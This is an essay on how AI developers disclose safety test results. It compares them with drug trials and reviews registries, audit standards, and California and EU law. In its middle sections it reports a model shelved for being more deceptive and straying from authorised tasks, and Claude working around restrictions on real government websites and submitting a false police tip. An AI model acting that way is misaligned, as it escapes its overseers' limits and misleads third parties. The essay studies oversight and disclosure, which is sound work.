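Outside reviews of AI developers can be published without heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

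Money is less of a problem here than in medicine because METR accepts no payment for these evaluations, though it does receive access to the models and free use of them. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports on particular models, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three, done without the developer's involvement, all cover models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. For most other models, METR has depended on an invitation from the developer, and an assessor that embarrasses a developer may worry about not being invited again.

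### Results that hurt the developer

Developers sometimes act on bad results, even to their own disadvantage. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

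This is good evidence that internal tests don't exist only to reassure the public. OpenAI gave up a product launch, and its rivals and customers learned why. The disclosure also helps readers interpret the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, because they know that at least one earlier version failed. They could not have learned that from a passing score alone. They still don't know how many versions OpenAI tested between the two.

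In October Anthropic published an account of its own failures, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

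In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, both from October 2026. Part of the delay came from Anthropic not noticing the incident, which is a failure of monitoring rather than disclosure, but the case still shows the weakness of letting the company decide when to report.

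These cases show that developers can be candid, but not how often they are. A drug company that publishes one failed trial may have left others unpublished. Researchers found the missing antidepressant trials only because the FDA had a complete list, and no comparable list exists for AI safety tests.

### Test plans, reporting standards and laws

A developer could create such a list by registering its final round of tests before running them. The list would name each test, the versions of the model to be tested, the number of tries, the scoring rule, how refusals would be handled and the threshold. The developer would have to report a result for every entry. Singh and colleagues propose something similar for Chatbot Arena. Every score would become permanent once a company submitted a version, and each company could test only a few versions at once (they suggest three).

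Registering every test would be impractical, because developers test models constantly while building them. A public registry would also reveal upcoming products to competitors. A developer could instead deposit a dated test plan with an outside body, which would publish it when the model went on sale. As with drug trials, this would help only if someone compared the plan with the reported results, which for a model are in the system card.

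A reporting standard would deal with results the developer does publish. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a common structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. They would have to disclose financial ties with the auditor, and standard terms would stop them from shopping for a lenient one. Where secrecy is necessary, the public would get a summary or redacted version, while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report.

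California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

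The ban on misleading statements could cover an extreme case of spin, but probably not a sentence like "not yet by a factor of 2", which was accurate but incomplete. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small. The Act's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which the fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The European Union relies more on reports to officials. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice also agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, while the public gets at most a summary. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that a company that signs must also make someone responsible for checking how it manages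 the models' risks, and report the findings to its board. The Code places no direct duty on an outside assessor, so a company can use its own auditors for this.

Neither system requires a developer to register its scoring rules before a test or to publish the score of every version it tried. The AI Office receives a longer report than the public does, so it is better placed to notice when the wording doesn't match the evidence. It could compare the two reports, as Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files with journal articles, but it would still miss any test that the developer left out of both.
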